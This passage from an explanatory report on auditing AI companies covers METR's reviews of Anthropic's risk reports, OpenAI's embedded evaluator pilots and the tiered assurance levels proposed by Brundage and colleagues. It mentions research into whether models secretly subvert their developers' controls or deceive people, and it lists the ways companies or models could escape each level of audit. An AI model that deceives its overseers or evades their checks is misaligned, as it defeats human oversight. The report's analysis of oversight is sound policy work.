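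The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment. An honest audit of an AI provider might have much less effect if the regulator could impose only a small fine.

Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found other evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

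AI audits would also be harder to re-check than smokestack inspections. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but by then a provider may have replaced its model several times, so the provider has to save old versions for the second team. No instrument measures how many updates a provider has hidden, either. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether an inspector reports it. A regulator could adapt this by asking a provider to leave harmless updates out of the log before an audit. If auditors found seven of ten such updates, the regulator could roughly estimate what share of real ones they would catch. Bova and colleagues recommend withholding pay from auditors who miss things, and this test would give a government some of the information it needs to do so.

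Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors, and the AI industry has few. Many people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would inspect, or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, make other team members disclose theirs, and require a gap between working for a company and auditing it. They also want AI companies to stop paying their own auditors, and hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026. Gujarat's experience suggests that changing who pays matters more than certificates and limits on repeat audits, since Gujarat already had both.

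### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks several times. Its two latest reviews, both from autumn 2026, cover different parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and METR had much more evidence for the second.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue goals the company did not intend. They based the review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the review, but kept its conclusions.

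The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models had limited abilities, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Access to non-public material made their review more critical, because examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. But reviewers who only read a company's own report can't discover an update that the company left out of it.

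For the second review, published on 5 November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

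Anthropic has promised to go further. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that commercial and political interests would determine what the company redacted. Edwards and Chiodo also expect evaluators who share an office and socialise with employees to find it harder to criticise them.

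METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties don't compromise its judgment. But Anthropic allowed METR to publish them, so they don't resolve the concern about revocation.

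### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, offering evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

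Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of the pilot. Transluce staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company's tests detect problems such as deception. They would see a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access. It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

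The terms also protect Transluce in some ways. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to employee-level access, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

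Apollo Research agreed to a longer pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing publicly about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent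 Safety Audit*, quotes OpenAI's earlier offer, which included selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and access to researchers. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, considered the access now on offer too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test.

Words like "selected" and "relevant" gave OpenAI some discretion over what Apollo would see, so both sides could believe they were following the agreement. The dispute became public partly because Apollo had secured the right to describe its working conditions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report.

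| Assessment | Main evidence | What the company controls | What the evaluator may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redactions and publication | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report and extensive non-public data | Redactions of non-public information | Whether redactions affected its findings |
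| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Staff approval, further access, redaction requests, results on internal models | Refused requests and their effects |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Still in dispute | Access and removal of confidential information | The limits on its work |

All four concern the behaviour or abilities of AI models. None of the published aims includes comparing the models that customers use with a declared list, so these evaluators could do excellent work without learning of an unreported update. Apollo might come across an unrecorded version if OpenAI gave it complete training records.

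### Audits that assume the company may lie

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs, according to how confident the auditor can be and how much it must take on trust. Several of the report's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from greater demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they specify what each kind of audit would miss.

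| Level | Checks relevant to hidden updates | What could still escape | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box tests of several versions, with some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | Tests that the audited and deployed models match, and samples of training and computing records | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
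| AAL-3 | Full access to models, continuous monitoring and detailed compute accounting | Tampered monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

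AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors would routinely check that they had tested the model customers receive. They would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors could find most concealment, including large secret training runs, but the brief retraining of the credit model would probably fall below any threshold for computing power. AAL-4 audits are meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs.

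AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company had plenty of money and would use every opportunity to cheat. They would take sample processors apart to look for tampering and pay whistleblowers who revealed unrecorded computing. Several teams would work separately, with different tools and information, so that deceiving one would not deceive the rest. Other specialists would attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part, and that countries might one day use such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

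Current arrangements are far from this. METR's October review relied on a single document, so it involved less direct testing than AAL-1. Transluce's pilot resembles AAL-1, with some of the internal records expected at AAL-2. OpenAI knows when Transluce's evaluators will arrive, who they are and which models they will see. A company audited at AAL-4 would control none of these. However, Transluce's evaluators are mainly examining whether OpenAI's models deceive people, and a company might cooperate sincerely with that work.

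A bank needs to know whether one model changed without notice, which doesn't require AAL-4 assurance about everything its vendor does. The bank could write the most useful parts of AAL-4 into its contract: unannounced visits, an auditor the vendor didn't choose, and a second team that re-checks some of the results. A vendor with many other customers might refuse these terms.

A regulator is in a stronger position than METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which depend on the companies' consent. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings. The specialist firms could still do much of the technical work of an inspection, with a public authority choosing them, paying them and deciding what they examine.
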